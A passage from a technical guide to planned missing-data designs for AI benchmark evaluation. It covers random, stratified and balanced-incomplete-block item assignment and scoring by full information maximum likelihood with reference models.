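Other errors don't shrink with more items or more runs. When another AI model grades the answers, it may consistently favour one model's style. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) separates this preference from the rest of the error and points out that only additional judges reduce it. If a judge overrates a model by 2 points on average, that model's score will be 2 points too high whether it answers 100 items or 10,000.

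## Deciding which items go to which models

Once a lab knows how many items it can run, the simplest way to assign them is to draw a separate random sample for each model. More structured designs control how many items two models share, or how often two parts of the battery go to the same model.

### Random draws

In an independent draw, the lab picks *n* of the battery's *N* items at random for each model, drawing from the full battery every time. If *n* is 2,000 and *N* is 10,000, each model runs 20% of the battery. Every item has the same chance of selection, so the unweighted percentage correct is an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy on the full battery. Any two models share about 400 items, because each of the 2,000 items given to one has a 20% chance of being given to the other.

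Random draws also meet the assumption of uniform sampling, which the standard guarantees for filling in a table's missing cells require. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that published scores violate this assumption.

The weakness of this design is uneven coverage of small parts of the battery. Each model would get 13 tasks on average from a 66-task benchmark, but one might get eight and another 19. With 14 models, about 440 of the 10,000 items would go to no model. The analysis can also be slower. *Comparing Alternatives to the Three-Form Planned Missing Data Design* (Schoemann, Moore and colleagues, 2024) simulated surveys of 100 to 700 people in which each person skipped a quarter of 24 questions. Independent draws gave estimates as accurate as those from three fixed forms, but the statistical model took two to three times as long to fit because there were many more patterns of missing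 answers.

A stratified draw divides the battery into groups, such as benchmarks or topics, and takes a fixed number of items at random from each. Taking 20% of every benchmark gives each model 13 of the 66 tasks. Stratifying also reduces the error of the overall score when accuracy differs between groups. Suppose a model solves 90% of one half of the battery and 50% of the other. A simple random draw of 2,000 items estimates its accuracy on the full battery with an error of 0.92 points. Drawing exactly 1,000 from each half reduces the error to 0.82 points, because the share of items from each half no longer varies between draws.

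Stratifying doesn't make a small benchmark's own score precise. For a model with 70% accuracy, running 13 of 66 tasks gives a score with a standard error of about 11 points. A lab that needs a precise score for that benchmark has to run a larger share of its tasks and adjust their weights to account for the larger share.

### One short form for every model

The lab can also draw one sample of items and give it to every model. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, sampled 1,497 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions (12%), in proportion to the size of its 14 subjects. Six small open models got between 23.8% and 29.1% of them right. Because all six answered the same questions, they could be compared question by question, which cut the standard error of the difference between two models from about 1.6 percentage points to 1.28.

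The same five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly with or without the extra precision. Only three of the five remained significant after correcting for the 15 comparisons. The shared questions helped more in testing whether the six models differed at all. The test statistic rose from 2.90 to 4.45, and the probability of so large a value by chance fell from 1.3% to 0.05%.

Giving every model the same form allows good comparisons and an unbiased score for each model, but provides no information about the other 88% of the questions. Developers who see results on the same form for months may end up tuning their models to it.

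*Coresets Before Score Sets* chooses the common subset with an algorithm instead of at random. The algorithm uses a measure of similarity between prompts, and its settings were tuned on 12 models. A well-chosen subset may represent the battery better than a random one of the same size. But some items have no chance of selection, so randomness no longer guarantees an unbiased score. The lab has to assume that new models will behave on the omitted prompts much as earlier ones did.

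### The three-form design

The three-form design of Graham and colleagues splits the battery into four blocks, X, A, B and C. Each model gets one of three forms, which contains X and two of the other blocks. If the blocks are equal in size, each model runs 75% of the battery, and two models on different forms share half of it.

Each pair of the blocks A, B and C goes to a different third of the models, so with enough models the lab can estimate how results on one block relate to results on another. No model runs all three, so the lab can't directly test whether the relation between A and B depends on performance on C. Slides from NISS (2012), a US statistics institute, list such higher-order interactions as a limit of the design.

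The saving of 25% is small, but more blocks increase it. Rhemtulla and Hancock (2016), in *Planned Missing Data Designs in Educational Psychology Research*, give the figures for designs in which every form contains X and two other blocks. The shares below leave out X:

| Blocks besides X | Forms | Share of their items on each form | Share of test-takers who answer any given pair |
|---|---|---|---|
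| 3 | 3 | 67% | 1 in 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 50% | 1 in 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 40% | 1 in 10 |
| 6 | 15 | 33% | 1 in 15 |

Block X can be any size. Rhemtulla and Hancock suggest filling it with the variables that matter most to the study and the most reliable items from each scale, and they mention one study that put half of its items there. An AI lab might use X for the tests it relies on to decide whether it can release a model.

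An item in X always runs, but an item in any other block has only a two in three chance of running, so a plain percentage correct gives X too much weight. Suppose the four blocks are equal in size and a model can solve 50% of X and 80% of each of the others. Its accuracy on the full battery is 72.5%, but its plain percentage on any form is 70%. Counting each item outside X one and a half times gives (50 + 1.5 × 80 + 1.5 × 80)/4, which is 72.5%.

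Weighting makes the score right on average over the three forms, but not on each form. If a model can solve 70% of X, 80% of A, 70% of B and 60% of C, its accuracy on the full battery is 70%. Its weighted score is 73.75% on the form that leaves out C and 66.25% on the form that leaves out A. Rhemtulla and Hancock describe a similar problem in clinical questionnaires. Researchers removed 25% or 50% of the answers from complete data and scored each person by the average of the remaining items. These scores differed significantly from the scores on the complete data. The researchers advised using planned gaps for individual scores only when the items on a scale agree closely with one another.

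The design also needs many test-takers to estimate relations between measures. Schoemann and colleagues say it needs at least 100 people, and few labs have that many models to test at once. They cite *Planned missing data designs with small sample sizes*, which simulated three-form surveys to find out how small the sample could be.

### Balanced incomplete blocks

Without a block X, the choice of forms needs more care. Gonzalez and Rutkowski give an example with three blocks and only two forms, AB and BC. No test-taker answers both A and C, so nobody can compute how results on those two blocks correlate. B also gets twice as many answers as A or C. Adding the form CA solves both problems.

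A balanced incomplete block design extends this to larger batteries. Every form contains the same number of blocks, every block appears on the same number of forms, and every pair of blocks appears together on the same number of forms. NCES's *Example of a BIB Design* shows NAEP's version with five blocks and ten booklets:

AB, BC, CD, DE, EA, AC, BD, CE, DA, EB.

Each student answers two of the five blocks, or 40% of the items if the blocks are the same size. Each block appears in four booklets, twice in first place and twice in second, and each pair of blocks appears together in one booklet. Balancing the positions matters for students, but an AI lab can usually ignore it.

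Not every combination of numbers works. Suppose there are *v* blocks and *b* forms, with *k* blocks on each form, *r* forms for each block and *λ* forms for each pair of blocks. Then

*bk* = *vr* and *r*(*k* − 1) = *λ*(*v* − 1).

Each side of the first equation counts the total number of places for blocks across all the forms. The second equation counts one block's pairings with other blocks. The block appears with *k* − 1 others on each of its *r* forms, and it has to appear with each of the *v* − 1 other blocks *λ* times. In NAEP's example the equations are 10 × 2 = 5 × 4 and 4 × 1 = 1 × 4. A lab with six blocks that wants three on each form can't put each pair together exactly once, because *r* would have to be 2.5. It needs ten forms, with each pair together on two of them.

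In the five-block design, some booklets, such as AB and CD, have no items in common. This hardly matters in a survey that reports only group averages, but an AI lab that gave those booklets to two candidate models could not compare the models on the same items.

### Seven blocks and fourteen models

A design with seven blocks and seven forms avoids this problem. Gonzalez and Rutkowski report that NAEP was the first educational assessment to use it and that TIMSS and PISA have used extensions of it.

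| Form | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × | × | | × | | | |
| 2 | | × | × | | × | | |
| 3 | | | × | × | | × | |
| 4 | | | | × | × | | × |
| 5 | × | | | | × | × | |
| 6 | | × | | | | × | × |
| 7 | × | | × | | | | × |

Each form has three of the seven blocks, so each model runs 43% of the battery. With 10,000 items, a block has about 1,430 items and a form about 4,290. Each pair of blocks appears together on exactly one form. Any two forms have exactly one block in common, so two models on different forms share about 1,430 items.

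Suppose a lab has 14 models and randomly assigns two to each form. Each block is on three forms, so six models run it. Each pair of blocks is on only one form, so only two models run both. A correlation calculated from two models is always +1 or −1, or undefined if the models tie on either block, so it can't be used to estimate the true correlation. To have 100 models run every pair of blocks, the lab would need 700 models, 100 for each of the seven forms.

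School surveys have enough students for this. Gonzalez and Rutkowski tested the design by simulating 4,000 students and 56 items. With 24 items per student, each item got about 1,700 answers, and the estimated difficulties had a correlation of 0.996 with the true ones. Estimates of each student's ability had a correlation of 0.946 with the true values, down from 0.974 when everyone answered all 56 items. The ability estimates were also pulled towards the average, so a true gap of 1.39 standard deviations between two groups of students appeared as 1.30 with 24 items per student and 1.10 with eight. The simulated students followed the statistical model perfectly, so real answers would probably give worse results.

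Even in a large survey, one student in seven may be too few to answer each pair of questions. In simulations based on PISA data, Su, in *An Evaluation of Planned Missing Data Designs in Large Surveys*, found that averages were unbiased in samples of more than 1,000 even when no one answered both questions in a pair. The bias in correlations became negligible only when about 20% of people had answered both. In the seven-block design 14% of students answer both, and in NAEP's five-block design 10% do.

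The lab can avoid much of the problem by putting a seventh of each benchmark in each of the seven blocks. All 14 models then have scores on both the coding and mathematics benchmarks, whereas only two would if block A were the coding benchmark and block B the mathematics benchmark. Fourteen models still give only a rough estimate of the correlation between two benchmarks. If the true correlation is 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.2.

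Rhemtulla and Hancock recommend the same approach for studying relations between different traits, because a person's answers to some questions on a scale carry much of the information in the missing ones. In one simulation, standard errors were only 1.2% larger than with complete data when strongly related questions were in different blocks. They were 32% larger when all the questions were weakly related. Putting whole scales in separate blocks was more efficient for some other purposes, including estimating each scale's average. But AI labs usually want a score for every model on every benchmark, and that arrangement would leave some models without scores on some benchmarks.

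### Partially balanced blocks

The number of forms in a balanced design can grow quickly. With eight blocks and two on each form, the design needs 28 forms, one for each pair of blocks. A partially balanced design uses fewer forms by leaving out the pairs that matter least.

In NCES's *Example of a Partially Balanced Incomplete Block (pBIB) Design*, blocks A to D cover one content area and blocks E to H another. Twelve booklets contain all the pairs within each area, and four more link the areas with the pairs CG, DH, EB and FA. Each student answers a quarter of the items. NAEP can estimate how any two blocks in the same area relate, but it has direct evidence on only four of the 16 pairs that cross areas.

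An AI lab could use this design to reduce set-up work by pairing blocks that need the same software environment. If it wants to know whether a cheap coding test predicts results on expensive agent tasks, it should pair blocks from different areas instead. In either case, two models often have no block in common, as when one gets form AC and the other gets form BD.

### How shared items affect a comparison

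The number of shared items affects how precisely a lab can compare two models. Suppose each model runs *n* items, scores on single items have variance *σ*², and the two models' scores on the same item have correlation *ρ*. Each model's average score then has variance *σ*²/*n*, and the variance of the difference between the averages is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance.

To find the covariance, write each average as a sum of *n* scores divided by *n*. Multiplying the two sums gives *n*² pairs of scores. If the items are independent draws from a large population, only pairs with the same item in both places contribute. With *m* shared items there are *m* such pairs, each with covariance *ρσ*², so the covariance of the averages is *mρσ*²/*n*². The standard error of the difference is therefore

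√((2*σ*²/*n*) × (1 − *ρm*/*n*)).

When *m* = 0, this is the formula for two separate samples, and when *m* = *n*, it matches Miller's formula for models that answer the same questions. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for forms of different lengths, in which the covariance is *mρσ*²/(*n*₁*n*₂).

At 70% accuracy *σ*² is 0.21, and Miller uses a correlation of 0.5 as an example. With 2,000 items per model and 400 of them shared, the error for generalized accuracy is √(0.00021 × 0.9), or 1.37 points. If all 2,000 are shared, it is √(0.00021 × 0.5), or 1.02 points. For fixed-battery accuracy, the errors are 1.30 and 0.92 points. Independent draws would need about 3,330 items per model to match the error with all 2,000 items shared.

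The gain from sharing items depends on how similar the models are. The errors that Mandujano Reyes reports for six small models imply a correlation of only about 0.36. At that correlation, the two figures for generalized accuracy would become 1.40 and 1.16. Two versions of one model may agree much more closely. At a correlation of 0.8, the error would be 1.33 points with 400 shared items and 0.65 with all 2,000 shared. Sharing items is therefore most useful for finding small differences between similar models.

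The next table applies the formula to the other designs, with 10,000 items, 14 models and a correlation of 0.5. It assumes the lab split the items into equal blocks at random. The errors are for the difference between two models on different forms, except in the common-form design, where all models take the same items.

| Design | Items per model | Items two models share | Error of the difference | Items that at least one model runs |
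|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draw | 2,000 | about 400 | 1.37 | about 9,560 |
| One common form | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.02 | 2,000 |
| Three forms | 7,500 | 5,000 | 0.61 | 10,000 |
| Five blocks, ten forms | 4,000 | 0 or 2,000 | 1.02 or 0.89 | 10,000 |
| Seven blocks, seven forms | about 4,290 | about 1,430 | 0.90 | 10,000 |
| Eight blocks, 16 forms | 2,500 | 0 or 1,250 | 1.30 or 1.12 | 10,000 |

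Running two models on 4,000 items each, with none in common, compares them no better than running both on the same 2,000. In the seven-block design, the error in comparing two models is 0.70 rather than 0.90 if they get the same form. If a lab knows in advance which two models it most wants to compare, it can randomly choose one form for both.

Giving models different items is better when the lab wants to learn about the battery or about the whole group of models. The average score of all 14 models has an error of 0.42 points when each model gets an independent draw of 2,000 items, and 0.75 points when they all get the same 2,000. Different forms also give the lab at least a few answers on nearly every item, which helps it find broken questions and estimate difficulties. A mixture of common and separately drawn items gives part of the benefit of each design. If all models share 1,000 items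 and each draws another 1,000 from the rest, the error of a difference between two models is 1.23 points.

A lab with reference models has less need for wide coverage, since those models have already run the whole battery. The lab can also compare a target model with a reference model with an error of 1.02 points, whichever 2,000 items the target ran, because the reference model ran them too. For choosing between a few new models, it is therefore usually best to give them all the same stratified form. Fisch and colleagues' experiments support this, since sharing items made the differences between target models more precise and barely affected the precision of individual scores. Different forms are worth the loss of precision when there are many models or few reference results.

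### Practical rules

Items that share a passage, a codebase or a running environment should usually stay together in one block. The lab then does the set-up only once, and no model is given the third step of a task without the first two. Rhemtulla and Hancock cite a similar problem in a survey, where leaving out the middle items of a scale changed people's responses to later ones.

Keeping families of related items together makes each model's score less precise. If the items in a family can run separately without using more resources, as translations of one problem can, the lab can reduce the error by spreading them over different blocks, so that each model answers items from more families.

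Blocks should match in topic and difficulty, so that a model's score depends as little as possible on which form it gets. A lab can measure an item's difficulty by the share of reference models that solve it. To build seven blocks, the lab ranks the items within each topic from easiest to hardest, splits the ranking into groups of seven, and randomly assigns one item from each group to each block. It can treat families of items that have to stay together as single units in the same process.

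The lab should run some reference models on the whole battery. Each one answers every item, so in the 14-model example, ten reference models would raise the number of models that answer both blocks in any pair from 2 to 12. The reference models should resemble the models the lab expects to test, because an item that was hard for last year's models may be easy for all of this year's.

The lab has to draw the items before it runs any model, using a fixed random seed so that anyone can repeat the draw. Mandujano Reyes published the seed, the code and the selected questions. The lab should also save the list of items on each form, because the same seed can produce a different draw in another version of the software. Without these records, nobody can tell whether the lab redrew the form until it liked the result. If a score's standard error is 0.92 points, picking the best of ten draws raises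 the score by about 1.4 points on average.

For models that arrive after the first round, the lab can prepare a random order of forms and give each new model the next one. A new version of an existing model should get its predecessor's form, because the two will probably agree on most items, so sharing a form makes a small improvement easier to detect. The lab should also add a few new items in case developers have tuned the new version to the old form.

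Some blocks will leak or become too easy, and replacing all of them at once would break the link with earlier results. Gonzalez and Rutkowski show how to renew the seven-block design over four years. Each year the organisers publish one form and replace its three blocks, keeping the other four to link results from one year to the next. By the fourth year only one of the original blocks is left. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that when the pool of items changes, ability estimates from different periods are not comparable unless the analyst adjusts them to a common scale. A lab can prepare for that adjustment by running its reference models on each new block while those models are still available.

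## Scoring by full information maximum likelihood

Percentage correct, weighted where necessary, is an unbiased score for a model that answered a random form. But any one form may be a little easier or harder than the whole battery, which raises or lowers the model's percentage. Full information maximum likelihood (FIML) can remove part of this error, because other models' answers show how easy the items were. The size of the reduction depends on how similar the models' answers are and on whether the analyst uses models or items as the rows of the table.

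### The likelihood of an incomplete table

FIML needs a statistical model of the scores. The usual choice is the multivariate normal distribution, which has a list of column means, *μ*, and a matrix Σ that holds the variance of each column and the covariance of each pair of columns. For row *i*, let *yᵢ* be the scores that the lab has, *pᵢ* the number of them, and *μᵢ* and Σ*ᵢ* the parts of *μ* and Σ for those columns. The log-likelihood of the row is

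−½ [*pᵢ* log 2π + log |Σ*ᵢ*| + (*yᵢ* − *μᵢ*)ᵀ Σ*ᵢ*⁻¹ (*yᵢ* − *μᵢ*)].

FIML chooses the *μ* and Σ that make the sum over all rows as large as possible. The last term is the squared distance between the row's scores and the means, measured in standard deviations and allowing for correlations. The closer the means are to the scores, the higher the likelihood. The determinant |Σ*ᵢ*| grows with the variances, so the middle term stops the analyst from improving the fit by assuming huge variances. The first term is a constant. When a row is missing a score, FIML drops that column from *μᵢ* and Σ*ᵢ* for that row and does not impute a value.

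*An introduction to modern missing data analyses* (2010) gives an invented example in which 20 students took an aptitude test and only the ten with the highest scores took an advanced mathematics course. Their average course grade was 81.80. If all 20 had taken the course, the average would have been 76.35. FIML uses the ten grades and all 20 aptitude scores to estimate that average at 76.12. The estimate is below 81.80 because the students without grades had lower aptitude scores, and aptitude is correlated with grades.

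### The EM algorithm

For most patterns of gaps no formula gives the best *μ* and Σ directly. Little (1974) notes that even under a normal distribution the equations are complicated and need an iterative solution. The standard one is the EM algorithm, short for expectation and maximization, which Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977) set out in general form. For the normal model it runs as follows:

1. Start with a guess at *μ* and Σ, such as the means and variances of the observed scores.
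2. In the expectation step, predict each row's missing scores from its observed ones. If *m* marks the missing columns and *o* the observed ones, the prediction is *μₘ* + Σ*ₘₒ*Σ*ₒₒ*⁻¹(*yₒ* − *μₒ*), as in an ordinary regression. Also compute the variance that the prediction leaves unexplained, Σ*ₘₘ* − Σ*ₘₒ*Σ*ₒₒ*⁻¹Σ*ₒₘ*.
3. In the maximization step, compute new means, variances and covariances from the completed table, adding the unexplained variance for the cells that were missing.
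4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Dempster and colleagues showed that the likelihood never falls from one round to the next. In the example of the 20 students, a grade rises by 4.938 points for each point of aptitude. If that slope stayed fixed, the estimated average grade would go from 81.80 to 78.96, 77.54 and 76.83 on its way to 76.12. Each round closes half the remaining distance because half the grades are missing. With 80% missing, it would close only a fifth. (A real run updates the slope as well.)

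The unexplained variance in step 3 matters because predicted scores lack the scatter of real ones. Treating predictions of the missing grades as real grades gives a correlation of 0.72 between aptitude and grades, compared with 0.55 in the complete data.

### When the analyst can ignore the gaps

The likelihood above says nothing about why a cell is empty. Enders (2022), in *Applied Missing Data Analysis*, explains when this is safe. Let *M* record which cells are empty, *θ* stand for the means and covariances, and *φ* for whatever determines the gaps. If scores are missing at random (MAR), the probability of the observed scores and the gaps together splits into two factors:

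*f*(*Y*ₒ, *M* | *θ*, *φ*) = *f*(*M* | *Y*ₒ, *φ*) × *f*(*Y*ₒ | *θ*).

As long as *φ* carries no information about *θ*, the first factor is the same for every *θ*, so it doesn't affect which one fits best. Under planned random assignment, this factor is the known probability of the draw. Enders adds that valid standard errors require the gaps to be MAR in every table the lab might have obtained, not only in the one it has. A draw made before any model runs meets this stricter condition too.

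FIML also lets the lab choose a target model's items based on reference models' scores, for instance by running more of the items that about half of those models solved. But the likelihood must then include the reference scores. Otherwise, the pattern of missing scores depends on data outside the analysis, which Enders calls "MNAR by omission". The same problem arises when a lab pools benchmarks that it sampled at different rates, so it should fit each benchmark separately.

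Crashes pose a greater risk of bias. For example, if a model runs out of time mostly on tasks it would have failed, and the lab records those tasks as missing, FIML will overestimate the model's score. Counting every timeout as a failure avoids this.

### Models as rows

FIML is infeasible on a response matrix with models in rows and single items in columns. With 10,000 items, Σ has about 50 million separate entries, but 14 models answering 2,000 items each provide only 28,000 scores. For most pairs of items, at most one model has answered both.

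The lab can reduce the number of parameters it has to estimate by using benchmark or block scores as columns. With ten benchmarks, it estimates ten means and 55 variances and covariances. A factor model reduces the number further by assuming that one underlying ability explains all the correlations. Model *i*'s score on benchmark *j* is then *μⱼ* + *λⱼθᵢ* plus an error, where *θᵢ* is the model's ability and *λⱼ* is how strongly the benchmark score depends on it. This leaves 30 parameters: a mean, a *λ* and an error variance for each benchmark.

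*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) uses whole benchmarks as columns. It estimates their correlations from incomplete public tables, either pair by pair or by EM, and predicts a new model's scores on benchmarks it has not run. Under matrix sampling, this layout ignores the sampling error in each benchmark score. A score from 13 tasks, with an error of 11 points, counts as being as reliable as one from 2,000 questions, and the estimated correlations are too low.

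Individual questions can stay in the analysis if something else limits the number of free parameters. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, predict a model's full benchmark score from its answers to a selected few per cent of the questions, using a relation learned from only 15 to 30 earlier models. Ordinary regression has no unique solution when there are more questions than models, so they use ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. With 30 earlier models, their predictions had smaller errors than those of existing methods, but the approach performed poorly when there were very few earlier models. The penalty also pulls predictions towards the average of the earlier models, so an unusually strong new model may get too low a score.

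Even a small factor model needs more rows than most labs have. *Planned missing data designs with small sample sizes* simulated three-form surveys of 60 to 300 people, with nine questions measuring three traits and 28% of the answers missing. With 60 people, FIML reached a solution in only 71% of the runs. The table shows how many people each method needed to reach a solution in at least 90% of runs with little bias:

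| Survey | FIML | Multiple imputation, 20 tables |
|---|---|---|
| Three traits, measured once | 90 | 115 |
| Three traits, measured twice | 80 | 115 |
| Effects between traits over three occasions | 130 | 175 |

FIML needed fewer people when each was measured twice, because answers from one occasion carry information about those missing from the other. *On the Joys of Missing Data* (Little, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2014) cites the same simulations but recommends about 180 people, the number at which every run of the simplest model reached a solution. Real data may require more people, because the simulated people followed the factor model exactly and the simulated questions measured the traits well.

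With enough models, evaluators can use this layout to estimate average scores and the relations between benchmarks in a population of models, which helps them decide which benchmarks are redundant. The layout is a more indirect way to measure how good a single model is.

### Items as rows

Transposing the table gives 10,000 rows and 14 columns. FIML now estimates 14 means and 105 variances and covariances from the same 28,000 scores. Each column mean is one model's accuracy, which is what the lab wants. The correlations measure how much the models tend to succeed on the same items. If two models share 400 items and the true correlation is 0.5, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.04.

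In this layout the items are the sample, so the means estimate generalized accuracy. Items that no target model ran still contribute through the reference models.

This adapts the survey method, which uses people as rows. *Learning More from Less* (2026) uses a similar approach. For each new model, it treats the items the model has answered as cases and regresses the model's scores on the share of earlier models that solved each item. It then predicts the model's scores on all the other items and adds them to the observed scores. This is regression rather than full likelihood, but the two are nearly the same when the reference scores are complete, as the case of two models shows.

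### One reference model and one target

Suppose a reference model has answered all *N* items, with score *xⱼ* on item *j*, and a target has answered a random *n* of them, with score *yⱼ*. Anderson (1957), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimates for a Multivariate Normal Distribution when some Observations are Missing*, introduced a way to avoid iteration in such cases. The joint probability of *x* and *y* equals the probability of *x* times the probability of *y* given *x*, so the likelihood splits into

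∏ *f*(*xⱼ* | *μₓ*, *σₓ*²) over all *N* items × ∏ *f*(*yⱼ* | *xⱼ*, *α*, *β*, *σₑ*²) over the *n* items that both ran.

The two products have no parameters in common, so the analyst can maximise each on its own. The first gives the reference model's average over the whole battery, *x̄*_N. The second is an ordinary regression of the target's scores on the reference's, with slope *β* and intercept *α* = *ȳ*ₙ − *βx̄*ₙ, where *ȳ*ₙ and *x̄*ₙ are the two models' averages on the target's form. The target's mean is *α* + *βμₓ*, which gives

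*ȳ*ₙ + *β*(*x̄*_N − *x̄*ₙ).

This is the target's observed accuracy, adjusted for how easy its items were for the reference model.

Suppose a target model runs 2,000 of a battery's 10,000 items and gets 74.1% right. The reference model solved 62% of those items but only 60% of the whole battery, so the form was slightly easier than the battery. The target solved 95% of the items the reference solved and 40% of those the reference missed. With right-or-wrong scores, the slope is the difference between these two rates, 0.55. The adjusted score is therefore 74.1 + 0.55 × (60 − 62), or 73.0%. Weighting the two rates by the reference's results on the whole battery gives the same answer: 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 40 = 73.0. So in this case FIML is post-stratification, with the items sorted by whether the reference model solved them.

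To find the gain in precision, write the target's score as *α* + *βx* + *e*, where *e* is the part that the reference model does not predict. If *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores, *e* has variance *σ*²(1 − *r*²) and the predicted part has variance *r*²*σ*². The estimate averages the predicted part over all *N* items and the unpredicted part over only *n*. For generalized accuracy its variance is

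*r*²*σ*²/*N* + (1 − *r*²)*σ*²/*n* = (*σ*²/*n*) × [1 − *r*²(1 − *n*/*N*)].

The factor in square brackets is the ratio of this variance to the variance of plain percentage correct. With *r* = 0.6, it is 1 − 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.712, so the standard error is 16% smaller.

For fixed-battery accuracy, the predicted part adds no error at all, because the lab knows the reference model's score on every item. The variance is (1 − *r*²)(1 − *n*/*N*)*σ*²/*n*, so the factor is simply 1 − *r*². The table gives standard errors in percentage points for 2,000 of 10,000 items and 70% accuracy:

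| Correlation with reference | Error, generalized accuracy | Error, fixed-battery accuracy | Simply sampled items needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 2,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.87 | about 2,160 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 2,500 |
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.73 | about 2,800 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.55 | about 4,100 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the error for generalized accuracy falls by less than 4%. The six small models that Mandujano Reyes compared had an implied correlation of about 0.36, which would reduce the error by about 5%. The reduction becomes large only when a reference model closely resembles the target, as an earlier version of the target would.

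The fixed-battery figures, in which the error falls from 0.92 to 0.73 points at a correlation of 0.6, leave out variation between runs. If this variation makes up a third of the variance, the error falls from 0.95 to 0.78 points instead.

Prediction-powered inference makes a similar adjustment, using a predictor that is easy to run in place of the reference model. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a matching rule of thumb that the required sample shrinks by about the share of variance the predictor explains.

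The adjustment adds little if the lab has already stratified its draw by difficulty, because a form with the right share of easy and hard items has *x̄*ₙ close to *x̄*_N. It also barely changes the difference between two targets that answered the same form, since an easy form raises both scores and FIML lowers both. The adjustment is most useful when targets answered different forms.

### More reference models and other predictors

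With several reference models, the squared multiple correlation *R*² replaces *r*² in these formulas. Each added model can only raise *R*² in principle, but the analyst has to estimate another slope from the target's *n* items. For normally distributed scores, estimating *k* slopes multiplies the unpredicted part of the variance by about

1 + (1 − *n*/*N*) × *k*/(*n* − *k* − 2).

With 2,000 of 10,000 items and ten reference models, the multiplier is 1.004. When the target runs only 13 of a benchmark's 66 tasks, the multiplier is 1.08 with one reference model but 9 with ten, which makes the estimate unusable. *Learning More from Less* likewise reports that using every earlier model as a separate predictor was less reliable on small samples than using their average. On small benchmarks, the lab should therefore combine its reference models into one difficulty score per item.

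If every target answers the same form, Anderson's method still gives the maximum likelihood estimates without iteration. It works whenever the gaps are monotone, meaning that the analyst can order the columns so that a row with a gap in one column also has gaps in every later column. For other patterns, *Efficient ML Estimation of the Multivariate Normal Distribution from Incomplete Data* (1999) suggests EM. Targets that answer different forms therefore need EM, which takes little computing with 14 columns.

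Reference models are auxiliary variables, which analysts add only because they predict the missing scores or which scores are missing. *An introduction to modern missing data analyses* uses school data in which a third of the students lacked a mathematics score for grade 12, but most had one for grade 9, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.86. By the formula above, adding the grade 9 score would cut the variance of the estimated grade 12 average by about a quarter. For AI items, auxiliary variables might include the share of people who solve the item, the length of the prompt or a cheap automatic grade for the answer.

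When the lab draws items at random, the only benefit auxiliary variables can bring is better precision, but if some scores are missing by accident, these variables can also reduce bias by making it more plausible that the gaps depend only on observed data. In a regression, adding an auxiliary variable as a predictor would change what the other coefficients mean. The saturated correlates model avoids this by letting the auxiliary variable correlate with the predictors and the outcome's error term without making it a predictor. Estimating column means doesn't require this precaution.

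### Right-or-wrong scores under a normal model

Scores of 0 and 1 don't follow a normal curve, but this does little harm when estimating accuracy from randomly drawn items. The two-model formula didn't assume normality when the reference's scores were 0 or 1. *Missing Values in Multivariate Analysis* also derives the general normal-theory estimator without assuming normality, as a regression repeated until the estimates stop changing. If the true relation between target and reference scores isn't a straight line, estimates from a large random sample lose some precision but have no appreciable bias.

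The shape matters more if the lab chose items by their reference scores. If it ran mostly items that about half the reference models solved, the regression has to extend a straight line to items that none of them solved, where it may predict a success rate below zero. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* cuts off such predictions at the limits of the scale. Item response models, which analysts usually fit by marginal maximum likelihood, use a curve that stays between 0 and 1.

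Right-or-wrong scores also limit the correlation. If one model solves 90% of the items and another 50%, their correlation can't exceed 0.33, even if the stronger model solves everything the weaker one does, because the stronger model's scores separate only the hardest tenth of the battery from the rest. For accuracies of 70% and 60%, the limit is 0.80. A reference model therefore has to be about as accurate as the target to be of much use. Averaging reference models of different strengths also helps, because the average separates easy, medium and hard items.

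Standard errors need more care than the scores. The usual ones come from the information matrix, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. Orchard and Woodbury (1972) recall that under general conditions the inverse of this matrix gives the variances and covariances of the estimates in large samples. That result assumes the model is right. Robust, or sandwich, standard errors replace *H*⁻¹ with *H*⁻¹*JH*⁻¹, where *H* is the curvature and *J* measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies from row to row. If the normal model is right, *J* and *H* are nearly equal, so the two formulas nearly agree.

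With items as rows, the robust version can also handle families of related items. The analyst sums the slopes within each family before computing *J*, so that ten questions about one passage count as one piece of evidence. Miller found that allowing for passages tripled the standard error on DROP, so on a test like that, skipping this step would matter far more than assuming a normal curve.

FIML software treats the rows as a sample from an unlimited population, so it reports the error for generalized accuracy, which would be 0.86 points in the example with a correlation of 0.6. A lab that wants fixed-battery accuracy can use the same score, but it has to calculate the smaller error of 0.73 points itself.

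### Different items for each model or the same items for all

For a fixed number of answers, a lab can run a few models on each of many items or all its models on fewer items. Rhemtulla, Savalei and Little (2016), in *On the Asymptotic Relative Efficiency of Planned Missingness Designs*, studied the equivalent choice in surveys between giving everyone part of a questionnaire and giving fewer people all of it. They calculated the large-sample variances of FIML estimates from the information matrix, without simulating data, for correlations between questions from 0.01 to 0.99.

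In the basic design, each person answered two of three sets of questions. Giving the whole questionnaire to two thirds as many people takes the same number of answers and gives every estimate a relative efficiency of 0.67. Adding the common set X of the three-form design raises that benchmark to 0.75. The main results were:

| What the study estimates | Part of the questions, everyone | All questions, fewer people |
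|---|---|---|
| Mean of a question | above 0.67, rising with the correlations | 0.67 |
| Covariance of two questions in different sets | 0.33 at a correlation of 0.2, about 0.8 at 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Regression coefficient between questions in different sets | about 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Regression coefficient between a question in X and one outside it | about 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Covariance of two latent traits, with X | about 0.90 | 0.75 |
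| Regression coefficient between latent traits, with X and trait correlations below 0.5 | about 0.85 | 0.75 |

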